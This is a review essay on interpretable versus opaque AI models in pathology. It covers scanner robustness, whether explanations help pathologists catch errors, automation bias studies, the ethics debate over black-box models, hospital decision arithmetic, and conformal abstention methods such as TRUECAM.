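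*One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (Hou and Huang, 2026) uses other regions of a slide to estimate how the scanner has shifted the embedding, and reduces the distance between embeddings from different scanners by 16.3% to 38.5%. Here too, a smaller distance may not mean more accurate diagnoses. In Witte and colleagues' prostate study, the original embedding lost 0.07 in AUC on unfamiliar preparations, and removing its scanner-related parts recovered only about 0.01 of that.

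### Measured features on other scanners

A change of colour should affect texture and brightness directly, but shape only if it moves the outline. Experiments mostly support this. Leo, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating stability of histomorphometric features across scanner and staining variations*, scanned 34 prostate slides on three scanners. Co-occurrence texture was the least stable feature type, differing significantly in 62% of comparisons. In the newer comparison of 192 prostate slides, the roundness of glandular structures was similar on all three scanners, while the area of the gland openings and of the epithelium differed. Roundness has no units, so an error in scale cancels out, whereas area changes by the square of the error.

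Leo, Elliott and colleagues (2018), in *Stable and discriminating features are predictive of cancer presence and Gleason grade*, tested whether stable features make better classifiers. They measured 242 features, mostly of glands, in 212 patients from four hospitals. They assessed each feature's stability by calculating how often its values in healthy tissue differed significantly between hospitals, which shouldn't happen if tissue preparation has no effect. They then trained five-feature classifiers on data from three hospitals and tested them on data from the fourth.

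The average AUC at the unseen hospital was 0.98 for separating regions that a pathologist had marked as clearly cancerous or clearly healthy. Even linear discriminant analysis, which uses a weighted sum of the features, reached 0.96 to 0.99. Separating Gleason pattern 3 from pattern 4 was much harder. The average AUC was 0.71 when the researchers chose features only for how well they separated the patterns, and 0.74 when they also excluded unstable features. This kind of selection is easy to inspect in an interpretable model because a person can see what an excluded feature measured, such as texture or spacing.

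Spacing features were often unstable for a different reason. Leo and colleagues show a region in which restoring 10% of the glands joined separate groups and greatly changed the map of neighbours. Measuring spacing requires finding nearly all the glands or nuclei, whereas a fair sample is enough to estimate their average shape. This matters for HoVer-Net, which found far fewer nuclei on unfamiliar bowel tissue but outlined those it found about as well as before.

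Colour correction isn't a reliable fix for measured features either. In Leo and colleagues' 2018 study, it raised average instability from 0.34 to 0.43, probably because the program re-outlined the glands on the corrected images and drew different borders. But in an experiment described in *Color standardization and optimization in whole slide imaging*, correcting the stain helped a program recognise 83.3% of nuclear material, up from 70.6%. *Signature maps for automatic identification of prostate cancer from colorimetric analysis* avoided the problem by using separate settings for each of three staining batches, but a hospital taking this approach would need new settings whenever its stain changed.

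Measured cell features vary somewhat even when nothing about the laboratory changes. Balan and Larson (2025), in *Reproducibility of digital pathology features*, ran HoVer-Net on neighbouring slices of 50 normal prostates, all stained in one batch and scanned on one machine. Counts, proportions and spacing of cell types had median intraclass correlations of 0.84 to 0.88, so roughly 12% to 16% of the variation in a typical feature came from the choice of slice and measurement error rather than differences between patients.

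A shift in a measured feature can still change a diagnosis. If a blurrier scanner makes the program draw outlines one pixel too wide, the probability of malignancy for the example nucleus in the invented single-cell model rises from 27% to 40%. But a hospital can find this error by measuring the same nuclei on both scanners.

### MorphGen: teaching a network to look at nuclei

If nuclear shape remains a reliable feature across hospitals, a deep network that relies on it might also perform better at new ones. *MorphGen* (Khan, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) tests this idea by training a network on three versions of each patch: the original image, a randomly altered copy, and a mask that shows only the outlines of the nuclei. Contrastive learning trains the network to match each patch with its mask. Because the mask contains no stain colour, the network can't use colour to make the match, but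 it can use the number, size, shape and arrangement of the nuclei.

MorphGen also averages its weights over several points in training, which tends to make a network less sensitive to small changes in the input. Khan and colleagues trained on data from a single source and tested on others, using the public collections CAMELYON17, BCSS and OCELOT. They report that MorphGen was more accurate on unseen data than rival methods and more resistant to staining artefacts. Its attention maps concentrated on nuclei and their arrangement, though such maps show only where attention was high.

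The result supports the idea that nuclear morphology is a good basis for diagnosis across hospitals. It doesn't show that an interpretable model would do as well, because MorphGen's classifier is still opaque and was compared with other deep networks. The masks also show only the outlines of nuclei, so a model can't learn chromatin texture from them. Khan and colleagues list that texture among the signs that stay useful across hospitals, but Leo and colleagues' results suggest that a change of scanner affects texture most.

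### Does the gap shrink, persist or reverse?

Too few studies have tested both kinds of model at another hospital to show whether the gap survives there. None of the paired comparisons on tissue sections or single cells reports scores for a measured-feature model and a deep network on the same patients from an outside hospital. Leo and colleagues tested only measured features, as Barman and colleagues did in their two outside groups of breast cancer patients. In the thyroid study, the measured features lost nearly six points on one collection when their settings were chosen on the other, but this result doesn't show how much a network would have lost.

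*Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. It grades prostate cancer with a sum of features named after patterns that pathologists recognise, such as cords of cells. On images from a hospital new to both models, it performed about as well as a network trained with the same labels. However, its features were learned by a network and named afterwards, so they aren't measurements that a person could repeat. Using named features also didn't stop the scanner from affecting the grade. Three pathologists had all placed one slide in the highest grade group, and the model did the same with images from two scanners but chose a lower group with the image from a third.

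Without direct tests, the best available guide is the size of the losses:

external gap = internal gap − (network's loss − measured features' loss).

UNI leads the measured features by 0.12 in AUC on reactive stroma in the prostate. If it lost 0.07, as the embedding in Witte and colleagues' study did on unfamiliar preparations, and the measured features lost nothing, its lead would shrink to 0.05. A lead of one or two points, as on the Herlev cervical cells, could easily reverse. But measured features usually lose some accuracy too, particularly when they include texture, and training the network to handle scanner differences reduces its loss. Large gaps therefore probably shrink without disappearing, while small ones are too uncertain for a hospital to rely on until it has tested both models on its own slides.

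## Whether seeing the reasons helps pathologists catch errors

Any model will make some wrong diagnoses at a new hospital. The main argument for an interpretable model is that a pathologist who sees its reasons can catch these errors. For this to work, the reason shown must be the one that produced the answer. The pathologist must also be able to judge that reason, have time to do so, and keep an independent opinion. If each of these four conditions held for 80% of wrong answers, independently of the others, the pathologist would catch only 41% of them. Seeing the reasons can also make a pathologist doubt right answers. If a pathologist catches two wrong answers in 100 but overturns two right ones, accuracy does not improve.

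### Whether the explanation shows the real reason

Innani and colleagues distinguish two properties of an explanation. It has "causal validity" if changing the highlighted feature changes the model's prediction, and "causability" if it helps a pathologist reach a clinically meaningful understanding. A pathologist at work can judge only whether a heatmap looks sensible, and one that highlights cancerous glands looks sensible even if the prediction depended on something else.

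Different methods highlight different areas for the same prediction, which is a warning sign. *AI Explanations for Cancer Diagnosis Face Trade-Offs* (Yesil Science, August 2026) reported that tools for explaining cancer diagnoses "cannot agree on what matters most". The report is based on da Silva's study of lymph node metastases, which used the Dice coefficient (twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas) to measure the overlap between pairs of heatmaps. The study included LIME, which hides pieces of the image and fits a simple formula to the resulting changes in the prediction.

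| Pair of methods | Dice coefficient |
|---|---|
| GradCAM++ and LIME averaged over three ways of cutting up the image | 0.71 |
| GradCAM++ and SHAP | 0.68 |
| GradCAM and LIME on a square grid | 0.52 |

If two heatmaps highlight areas of equal size, a coefficient of 0.52 means that 48% of each area lies outside the other. Da Silva interprets the higher values as convergence on the features that drive the decision. But two random maps that each covered half of a patch would score about 0.50, so the coefficients mean little without knowing the size of the highlighted areas.

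GradCAM++ matched the pathologists' outlines best and was nearly as faithful to the network as SHAP (0.57 against 0.61). This is a milder trade-off than Yesil Science describes when it writes that developers must choose between heatmaps that look right and heatmaps that are faithful. The two methods differ more in speed. GradCAM++ takes 0.06 seconds per patch and SHAP takes 14.2, so a slide of 10,000 patches needs ten minutes with GradCAM++ and 39 hours with SHAP.

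A misplaced heatmap can warn of an error, but some errors occur even when the heatmap is in the right place. *The Association Between Heatmap Position and the Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that four programs for classifying bowel polyps were more accurate when the heatmap covered more of the polyp. In *Towards Cellular-Scale Interpretability in Pathology Foundation Models for Biomarker Assessment* (2025), pathologists sorted a network's errors by cause. Some occurred because the network had responded to non-cancerous cells or background tissue, which a heatmap can reveal. Others occurred even though it had focused on the correct cells.

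### Whether a clinician can judge the reason

The largest test of whether explanations expose a faulty model comes from chest medicine. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They diagnosed two patients without AI and six with it. For three of the six, the predictions came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. A random half of the participants also saw heatmaps explaining the AI's predictions.

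Accuracy without AI was 73.0%. The table shows the change from that figure in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, heatmaps improved accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2), which is a fifth of the accuracy lost. The interval is wide enough that heatmaps could have recovered more than half of the loss or lowered accuracy further.

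These heatmaps did point to the fault. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describe a model that predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, with a heatmap that highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density. To catch the error, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, work out that the model was responding to age, and discount its prediction, which many apparently didn't do. The participants were general hospital clinicians, and specialists in reading images might have done better.

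*The Explainability Paradox* (Evans, Retzlaff and colleagues, 2022) studied how users respond to explanations from a program that assesses Ki-67, a protein found in dividing cells. According to the description of the questionnaire in Ecosyste.ms' *xai-in-digital-pathology*, participants saw seven types of explanation and answered four rating questions about how understandable, informative and useful each one was. Pathologists clearly preferred visual explanations. But the questionnaire didn't ask anyone to find a wrong answer, so it doesn't show whether the explanations they preferred protect patients. One of the seven types gave no reasons and only listed the cells about which the program was least confident, which may be a more direct way to find its errors.

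In other kinds of medical imaging, too, clinicians' opinions of explanations differ from how those explanations affect safety. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. The table covers only studies that measured the outcome directly.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive results |
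|---|---|---|
| Clinicians understand the explanation | 33 | 25 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 |
| Protection against wrong AI answers | 6 | 2 |

Two studies found that explanations improved safety, and both used explanations designed to make clinicians think again, for example by presenting opposing arguments. Of the other four studies, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians followed the AI in 86% of the cases where researchers had deliberately made its output wrong.

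A gain in accuracy may also come mostly from the AI's answer, with little from its explanation. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's answer, and 88.5% with both the answer and a heatmap. The increase from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

The best result for explanations comes from dermatology. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy of 79.9% with the AI's answer alone and 82.7% with explanations added. Accuracy rose for 34 of them and fell for 20. The average gain could come from catching more of the AI's wrong answers or from accepting more of its right ones. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025) looked at wrong answers separately, in the diagnosis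 of genetic syndromes from faces. Wrong predictions lowered participants' confidence by 0.154 with explanations and by 0.056 without them. A larger drop with explanations is the desired effect, but the difference is too uncertain to rely on.

### Whether pathologists keep their own judgement

People often accept a computer's answer without checking it, a tendency called automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years of experience. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with a program's estimate on the screen. For half the images, they had ten seconds. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold for one kind of DNA test.

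The program's advice brought the estimates closer to the truth on average. Without time pressure, the mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. But in 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, an expert moved the estimate across the 25% threshold to agree with the program. This corrected a wrong answer 29 times and made a right answer wrong 38 times. Those 38 cases are 7% of the assisted estimates, which is the paper's automation bias rate.

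That rate is hard to interpret. It includes all the estimates for which the program was right and could not have misled anyone, so the rate among experts who saw a wrong answer must be higher. But nobody repeated the task without AI, and some experts would have crossed the threshold the second time anyway. The program also made substantial errors on about half of the images.

The program's influence on the experts' estimates is clearer. On average, they moved about half of the way from their first estimate towards the program's (48% without time pressure and 54% with it). An expert who first estimated 20% and then saw the program's estimate of 40% would typically settle on about 30% and cross the threshold. Automation bias was no more frequent under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger, at 27.8 percentage points instead of 19.4. More experienced participants relied on the program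 less.

Moving half of the distance can be reasonable, because averaging two independent estimates usually improves accuracy. But experts also moved towards the program when it was wrong, though by less. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) analysed the same experiment and found that experts followed wrong advice more closely when it matched their own mistake. In such cases no disagreement prompts a second look, so a visible flaw in the program's reasoning might be the only warning.

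When a model is very accurate, pathologists may make more errors by rejecting its right answers than by accepting its wrong ones. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists' accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7% when they saw the model's predictions. The model was right 97.7% of the time, so its errors could account for at most 2.3 of the pathologists' 8.3 wrong diagnoses per 100. In at least six cases per 100, the pathologist saw a correct prediction and still gave a wrong diagnosis.

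An explanation that made every answer more persuasive would therefore have raised average accuracy in this trial while making the model's errors harder to catch. It would look like a success in a study that reports only average accuracy. The lung trial compared pathologists working with and without AI. *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026) made the same comparison, and its eight pathologists also did better with assistance. Neither comparison isolates the effect of seeing the model's reasons.

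### Reasons made of measurements

None of these experiments tests a diagnostic model built from measurements of nuclei and cytoplasm. Of the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, 37 used methods that assign importance to parts of the input, mostly shown as heatmaps, and only four used models that are interpretable by design.

The program in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment comes closest to showing pathologists the reasons for its answer. A neural network marks each cell as tumour or not, and the program's estimate is the percentage of cells marked as tumour. The experts could see the marks, along with example images, and check the estimate against the tissue, but they still showed automation bias. No group saw the estimate without the marks, so we can't tell from this experiment how many errors the marks prevented.

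*Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) explains its model's predictions in pathologists' terms, such as "enlarged nuclei" and "high nuclear-to-cytoplasmic ratio". Two or three of the model's top five concepts matched those that three pathologists chose. But the model scores these concepts without measuring them, so a pathologist can't check a score by measuring the cells.

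Measured features might expose errors better than heatmaps do. If a formula gave weight to age, a pathologist could read that in the formula instead of having to infer it from a highlighted bone. If a program merged two nuclei and reported one very large nucleus, a pathologist could see that the outline was wrong.

Other errors would remain hidden, because the diagnosis can be wrong even when the measurements are correct. For example, a normal columnar cell from the cervix has a high nucleus-to-cytoplasm ratio. If a program classified the cell as abnormal for that reason, it would be relying on a textbook sign of abnormality, which might persuade a hurried reader more than a heatmap would. Pathologists could also replace correct measurements with wrong ones. The Taiwanese cytologists who judged this ratio by eye mostly overestimated it.

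An experiment could settle whether measurements help pathologists catch errors by showing them the same answers with and without the measurements. It would need to include wrong answers caused by bad outlines and wrong answers based on good ones, and to count how often pathologists rejected right answers. If measurements raised the share of errors caught from 40% to 60%, the experiment would need about 95 readings of wrong answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or somewhat more because each pathologist would read several. About ten pathologists per group, each reading ten wrong answers, would be nearly enough.

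### Testing, audit, teaching and discovery

Readable reasons may be more useful to the people who test a model than to a pathologist with a patient waiting, because a tester can check a suspicion on hundreds of slides without having to decide about any one of them. Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025), in *From Explainable to Explained AI*, argue that a heatmap is only a measurement and that an explanation is a testable claim. They built a slide viewer that helps people test such claims by running the model on one small window of tissue after another. *SCALE* (2026) instead alters the tissue in an image in ways that a pathologist would find plausible and records whether the prediction changes. By varying the patient's apparent age in this way, a tester could have found the fault in Jabbour and colleagues' biased model before any clinician used it.

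After a patient is harmed, an investigator needs to know which step failed. If the hospital has stored a measured-feature model's outlines, measurements and weights, the investigator can repeat the calculation and find the failed step. With a deep network, the investigator can rerun the program and draw a heatmap, but different heatmap methods may highlight different areas, and each side in a dispute could choose the one that supports its case. Innani and colleagues want pathologists to be able to override a program's grade, record the disagreement in the report and trigger a review. That record would help an investigation with either kind of model.

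A program could give trainees immediate feedback by showing them the measured nucleus-to-cytoplasm ratio after they estimate it by eye. Da Silva suggests using square-grid LIME for teaching and audit but hasn't tested either use.

Explanations can also suggest signs of disease that nobody has described. A wrong explanation does less harm in this use because researchers can test it before anyone relies on it. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (2026) presents SCOPE, a method that produced hypotheses about such signs for 26 tasks in which a network predicts molecular traits from slides. A pathologist reviewed SCOPE's mistakes and found that the most common was naming something not expected in the organ. One cause was that the underlying network had nearly identical embeddings for "clear nucleus" and "corps rond", an abnormal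 skin cell.

Researchers therefore still have to choose among SCOPE's hypotheses and check them. Measured features make checking easier because they are exactly defined, so researchers can recompute them in new patients, as Beck and colleagues did with C-Path's features.

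## Whether an accuracy gap justifies an opaque model

When a deep network diagnoses more patients correctly than the best interpretable model, a hospital has to decide whether the extra correct diagnoses are worth the loss of readable reasons. The argument for choosing the network has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The opaque model is more accurate than any available interpretable model.
2. It stays more accurate on the patients it will serve.
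3. Greater accuracy benefits those patients.
4. Other safeguards can replace an understanding of how the model works.
5. The hospital should therefore use the opaque model.

The philosopher Alex John London gave the best-known defence of this view in 2019, when he wrote that "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) quote that line in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* and reply that a blanket preference for accuracy can be a lethal prejudice too. They and London disagree mainly about which side has to produce the evidence. London objects to a less accurate model only if nobody can show that it brings patients some benefit that offsets the added risk, and Hatherley and colleagues accept that opaque models could do medicine a lot of good.

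### Whether the accuracy is real and lasts

Rudin disputes the first premise and reports never having encountered a high-stakes problem that needed a fully opaque model. Rudin proposes two rules. The stricter rule would forbid opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker rule would let companies sell opaque models but require them to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

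In pathology, the stricter rule might have ruled out the older network for thyroid tumours, which did no better than measured features, but not the foundation model that led by 0.12 in AUC on prostate stroma. The rule would also need a definition of "equally well". Two hundred test cases are too few to distinguish an equally accurate model from one that is a few points worse, so a company could defend almost any opaque product by testing it on few patients. Rudin concedes that the rule, applied too broadly, could drive companies away from problems where machine learning would help.

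The reporting rule seems the better of the two for pathology because it requires a number rather than a judgment, and it would produce paired comparisons, which are now scarce. A company could still choose a weak interpretable model as the comparison, but publishing the result would encourage others to build a better one.

Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, question the second premise with an imagined example. A toxic factory raises the risk of severe cancer in one postal district, and an algorithm learns to favour a diagnosis of severe cancer whenever a scan from that district is doubtful. Five years later the factory has closed and the extra risk has gone, but the algorithm still favours that diagnosis. Patients have operations they don't need, and the overtreatment is hard to notice.

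With a readable formula, someone could find the weight on the postal district and remove it, but only if they looked at the formula again after the factory closed and realised why the weight was there. A pathology network that sees only slides can't learn a postal district directly, but it can learn a scanner's tint, and its accuracy can then fall on slides from an unfamiliar scanner.

Defenders of opaque models can answer that testing will catch such faults. Rudin describes a network for chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appears on images from one type of machine. According to Rudin, an interpretable model would have revealed the problem, but so would an opaque one with an explanation attached. For crude faults like this one, a heatmap and a test at another hospital may be enough. Neither can assure the hospital that the model will work on a new scanner, so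 the hospital needs to test the second premise repeatedly, whichever model it chooses.

### Whether accuracy is what benefits patients

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and nobody is sure why lithium steadies mood. London and others conclude that medicine already accepts treatments it can't explain, because what matters to a patient is that they work. Plausible explanations have also led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long preferred to remove the whole breast and the muscle beneath it because a theory of how breast cancer spreads made the larger operation seem safer. They gave it up only after clinical trials showed the theory was wrong.

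Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022), in *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare*, find the comparison of opaque models with drugs misguided because medicine demands more understanding of some tools than of others. For example, only specialists may operate a radiography machine because it can fail in ways the operator has to control. Véliz and colleagues add that aspirin works the same way every year, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new data.

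A hospital can partly answer that objection by freezing a network's weights, but the slides will still change. More importantly, drug trials usually measure what happens to patients, while most studies of pathology networks measure agreement with a reference diagnosis. The analogy with aspirin is therefore a good defence of an opaque model only if the model has improved patients' outcomes in a trial, rather than just achieved a high AUC.

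Hatherley and colleagues make this gap between accuracy and benefit their main objection to the third premise. They wrote in 2022 that even the most accurate medical AI systems lacked evidence of better outcomes for patients. A more accurate prostate program might, for example, find more small cancers that would never have caused harm, and some patients would then have unnecessary surgery. This objection is a reason to run trials with patients, but it also applies to interpretable models, so by itself it favours neither kind of model.

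Their second objection does favour interpretable models. Experts often reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results, especially after seeing the algorithm make a mistake. Studies have found this "algorithm aversion" where users perceive the algorithm as opaque. If pathologists ignore a program they don't understand, its accuracy is wasted. Hatherley and colleagues also cite interviews in which some pathologists wanted a program only to point out suspicious regions, and one said that for this "it doesn't have to be very accurate".

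Distrust can fade with experience, and a hospital could train its staff instead of buying a less accurate model. Patients may not share the experts' preference. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which members of two citizens' juries were less inclined to favor explanations over accuracy in healthcare than in other fields. Such a jury can show what informed members of the public would accept, but not which model will lead to fewer missed cancers.

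### A decision about 10,000 biopsies

Suppose a hospital examines 10,000 biopsies a year, of which 3,000 contain cancer. The opaque model has a sensitivity of 97% and the interpretable model 94%, with equal specificity. Pathologists review the results and catch 40% of the cancers that the opaque model misses. The last column of the table gives the recovery rate for the interpretable model at which both models would leave the same number of patients undiagnosed.

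| | Opaque model | Interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the program finds | 2,910 | 2,820 |
| Cancers the program misses | 90 | 180 |
| Misses that pathologists recover | 36 (40%) | 126 (70%) |
| Cancers still missed | 54 | 54 |

A gap of three points sounds small, but here it doubles the number of missed cancers. The recovery rate that the interpretable model needs is

r_I = 1 − (m_O / m_I) × (1 − r_O),

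where m_O and m_I are the cancers that the opaque and interpretable models miss, and r_O is the share of the opaque model's misses that pathologists recover. With sensitivities of 85% and 82%, the misses would be 450 and 540, and the required rate would be only 50%. The same three points therefore matter more when both models are very good.

The 70% may be harder to reach than it seems, because two models often fail on the same difficult cancers. Suppose the interpretable model misses all 90 of the cancers that the opaque model misses, and another 90. If pathologists again recover 40% of the shared misses, they must catch all of the other 90 to match the results with the opaque model. If readable reasons help them recover 60% of the shared misses, they must still catch 80% of the others.

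Readable reasons might make up for the 90 additional misses, since some of those misses might come from badly drawn outlines, which a pathologist can spot at a glance. But no study has measured these rates for a model built on cell measurements, and in the experiment with deliberately biased chest X-ray models, heatmaps recovered only about a fifth of the lost accuracy. On present evidence, a hospital shouldn't assume that readable reasons would compensate for the misses.

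A smaller difference in pathologists' behaviour would erase the opaque model's advantage if it affected how often they dismissed correct alarms. Suppose they wrongly dismiss 5% of the cancers that the opaque model finds and 2% of those that the interpretable model finds. Ignoring cancers that the model misses but pathologists catch, about 2,765 cancers would be detected with either model. Pathologists in the lung trial rejected correct answers at least this often, though the trial did not test whether readable reasons would have persuaded them.

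The opaque model's lead could also shrink before any pathologist is involved. If its sensitivity falls to 95% on the hospital's own slides and the interpretable model's stays at 94%, the opaque model misses 150 cases and the interpretable model misses 180. The interpretable model then needs a recovery rate of 50% instead of 70%.

False alarms matter more when cancer is rare and an alarm leads to an operation, as it may for a thyroid lump. Suppose that only 300 of 10,000 samples are cancer. The opaque model's sensitivity is again 97% and the interpretable model's is 94%, but their specificities are 92% and 95%. The opaque model finds nine more cancers and raises 291 more false alarms, or about 32 for each additional cancer. With the same percentages in the first population, which had 3,000 cancers, it would find 90 more cancers and raise 210 more false alarms, or about 2.3 for each additional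 cancer.

When the two differences are equal, the opaque model does less harm overall only if

harm of a missed cancer / harm of a false alarm > (1 − p) / p,

where p is the share of samples with cancer. The right-hand side is 32 at a prevalence of 3%. If an alarm costs a pathologist five minutes with the slide, the opaque model is clearly better. If it costs a healthy patient half a thyroid, it may well be worse. Moving the opaque model's cut-off would remove some false alarms at the price of some sensitivity, so the hospital should compare the two models at several cut-offs before it blames the network.

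### Reliability in place of understanding

The fourth premise has its fullest philosophical defence in Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*. They argue that a doctor can be justified in believing a program's result without knowing how the program reached it, provided that the program reliably gives correct results. They call this position computational reliabilism, and take over four signs of reliability from earlier work on computer simulations:

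- Developers have checked the program against known solutions and experimental data.
- Its results hold up when they vary the model, so the results are unlikely to be an artefact of one simplification.
- It has a record of use, including the failures.
- Experts in the field have judged it sound.

Durán and Jongsma also object to explanations of opaque models. An explanation usually comes from a second algorithm, and the user has to trust that this algorithm describes the first one correctly. If the second algorithm is also opaque, the user faces the same problem with it.

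This objection to heatmaps is sound, but it barely applies to a weighted sum of cell measurements, which needs no second algorithm to explain it. Only the outlines of the nuclei come from an opaque network.

In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam criticised the "false hope" of explainable AI. According to Cinà and colleagues, the three think explanations can be useful for examining a model's general behaviour, but not for judging a single patient's result, because the user often can't tell whether the explanation makes sense. Innani and colleagues count them among those who would accept a tool on the basis of clinical validation.

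Cinà and colleagues reply that the criticism applies mostly to images. A pixel has no meaning of its own, so when a heatmap highlights a kidney, the user can't know whether the network has recognised a kidney. But a doctor who sees that a patient's blood sugar drove a prediction can judge whether that is reasonable. Measuring cells turns an image into similarly meaningful quantities, such as nuclear area, so the criticism is much weaker for a short list of outline features than for a network with a heatmap. It is somewhat stronger for texture statistics, because pathologists have no intuition for them.

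*The Allure of Simplicity* compares post hoc explanation, reliabilism and models that are interpretable by design, and favours models that are interpretable by design. It is about healthcare in general, though, and this preference is easier to act on where the interpretable model is nearly as accurate as the opaque one.

Reliabilism also requires more evidence than its name may suggest. According to Innani and colleagues, most AI models in pathology lack the years of validation behind established medical devices, and researchers have not sufficiently studied how these models fail outside curated collections. A network with one good internal test and no record of use would lack at least one of the four signs. Durán and Jongsma's argument therefore permits some opaque models in principle but gives hospitals grounds to refuse many of the available ones.

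Durán and Jongsma do not claim that a reliable result settles what a doctor should do. Their example is an algorithm that predicts a dangerous infection in premature babies. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, and others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups believe the prediction and put safety first. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma again describe reliability as necessary but not sufficient for trust.

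Véliz and colleagues point out that Durán and Jongsma are inconsistent, saying that reliabilism does not require transparency but elsewhere calling transparency necessary for establishing that an opaque algorithm is reliable. The rest of Durán and Jongsma's paper fits better with the more modest reading that transparency is one useful sign of reliability among several. On that reading, an interpretable model would be easier to trust than an opaque one with the same test results.

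### Trials and monitoring

A randomised trial can show whether patients do better when their hospital uses a program, however the program works. Véliz and colleagues consider this the only way to find out whether an algorithm leads to overtreatment. Cinà and colleagues also want trials, but they reject the idea that hospitals must choose between trials and explanations. Trials are slow and expensive, they often exclude the kinds of patients a hospital sees, and their results can be out of date by the time they appear. Explanations can help developers discard implausible models before a trial begins. Cinà and colleagues say that most models are discarded at this stage, but give no figures.

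After a trial, the hospital has to keep checking that the program still works. If the opaque model's sensitivity fell from 97% to 94%, the hospital would need about 320 cancers with known diagnoses to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance threshold. At 3,000 cancers a year, it would collect that many in less than six weeks.

Monitoring a model's accuracy is difficult because the correct diagnoses may not be known. If pathologists rely on the model, a cancer it misses may be recorded as benign and discovered only years later. Monitoring therefore works only if pathologists read a random sample of slides without seeing the model's answer. This takes the same work for either kind of model, but an interpretable one gives an additional warning. A hospital can chart the average nuclear area and staining intensity every week, and a sudden jump after a new scanner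 arrives will show up before anyone knows the diagnoses.

### Programs that know when to abstain

A program can also hand difficult cases to a pathologist. Many programs report a probability with each answer, but a network may give 95% to answers that are right only 80% of the time. Conformal prediction sets the threshold for answering by the program's actual record. For a choice between two diagnoses, the simplest version works like this:

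1. Run the finished program on patients with known diagnoses whom it did not see in training.
2. For each patient, subtract the probability that the program gave to the true diagnosis from 1. A high result means that the program was badly wrong.
3. Find the value that 95% of these results do not exceed. With 99 patients, it is the 95th smallest.
4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis that would not exceed this value.

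If the value is 0.70, the program lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 30%. A patient with probabilities of 85% and 15% gets one diagnosis. A patient with 60% and 40% gets both, which is effectively no answer, so a pathologist decides.

TRUECAM, introduced in *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), applies this method to lung cancer. It is a wrapper for existing networks that distinguish the two main types, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. Besides using conformal prediction, it changes the network so that slides unlike the training slides stay far from them in the network's internal representation, which lets the program detect unfamiliar material. It also discards patches of tissue that are too ambiguous to help.

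With a target of 95%, TRUECAM reduced the number of patients misclassified by Inception-v3, an older network, from 14 to fewer than four, and referred about 15 to a pathologist. The original network's accuracy was 84.3%. If that figure holds for these patients, there were about 90 of them, and TRUECAM referred about one in six. Part of the improvement came from the change to the network's internal representation, which by itself raised accuracy to 87.5%. The foundation models UNI and CONCH made fewer errors before TRUECAM was applied and needed fewer referrals to reach the same target. A more accurate model therefore saves pathologists' time even when abstention keeps the error rate the same.

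Zhang and colleagues also tested 631 slides from cancers outside the lung, which the program was not meant to diagnose. Without TRUECAM, the networks often labelled them as one of the two lung cancers. TRUECAM reliably detected them before making a diagnosis, and when they made up half the slides, its error rate was the same as with lung slides alone. PolyU (2026), the Hong Kong university where the project is based, says the framework also works for subtypes of breast, brain and kidney cancer and for sorting slides into 46 cancer classes.

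The 95% guarantee counts referrals as successes, because a list that contains both diagnoses can't be wrong. A program that refers half its patients and is wrong about 5% of all patients is therefore wrong about 10% of those it diagnoses. The guarantee is also an average over all patients, so the error rate for a rare tumour could be much higher. It holds only if new patients resemble those used in the first step, which is why TRUECAM checks for unfamiliar slides.

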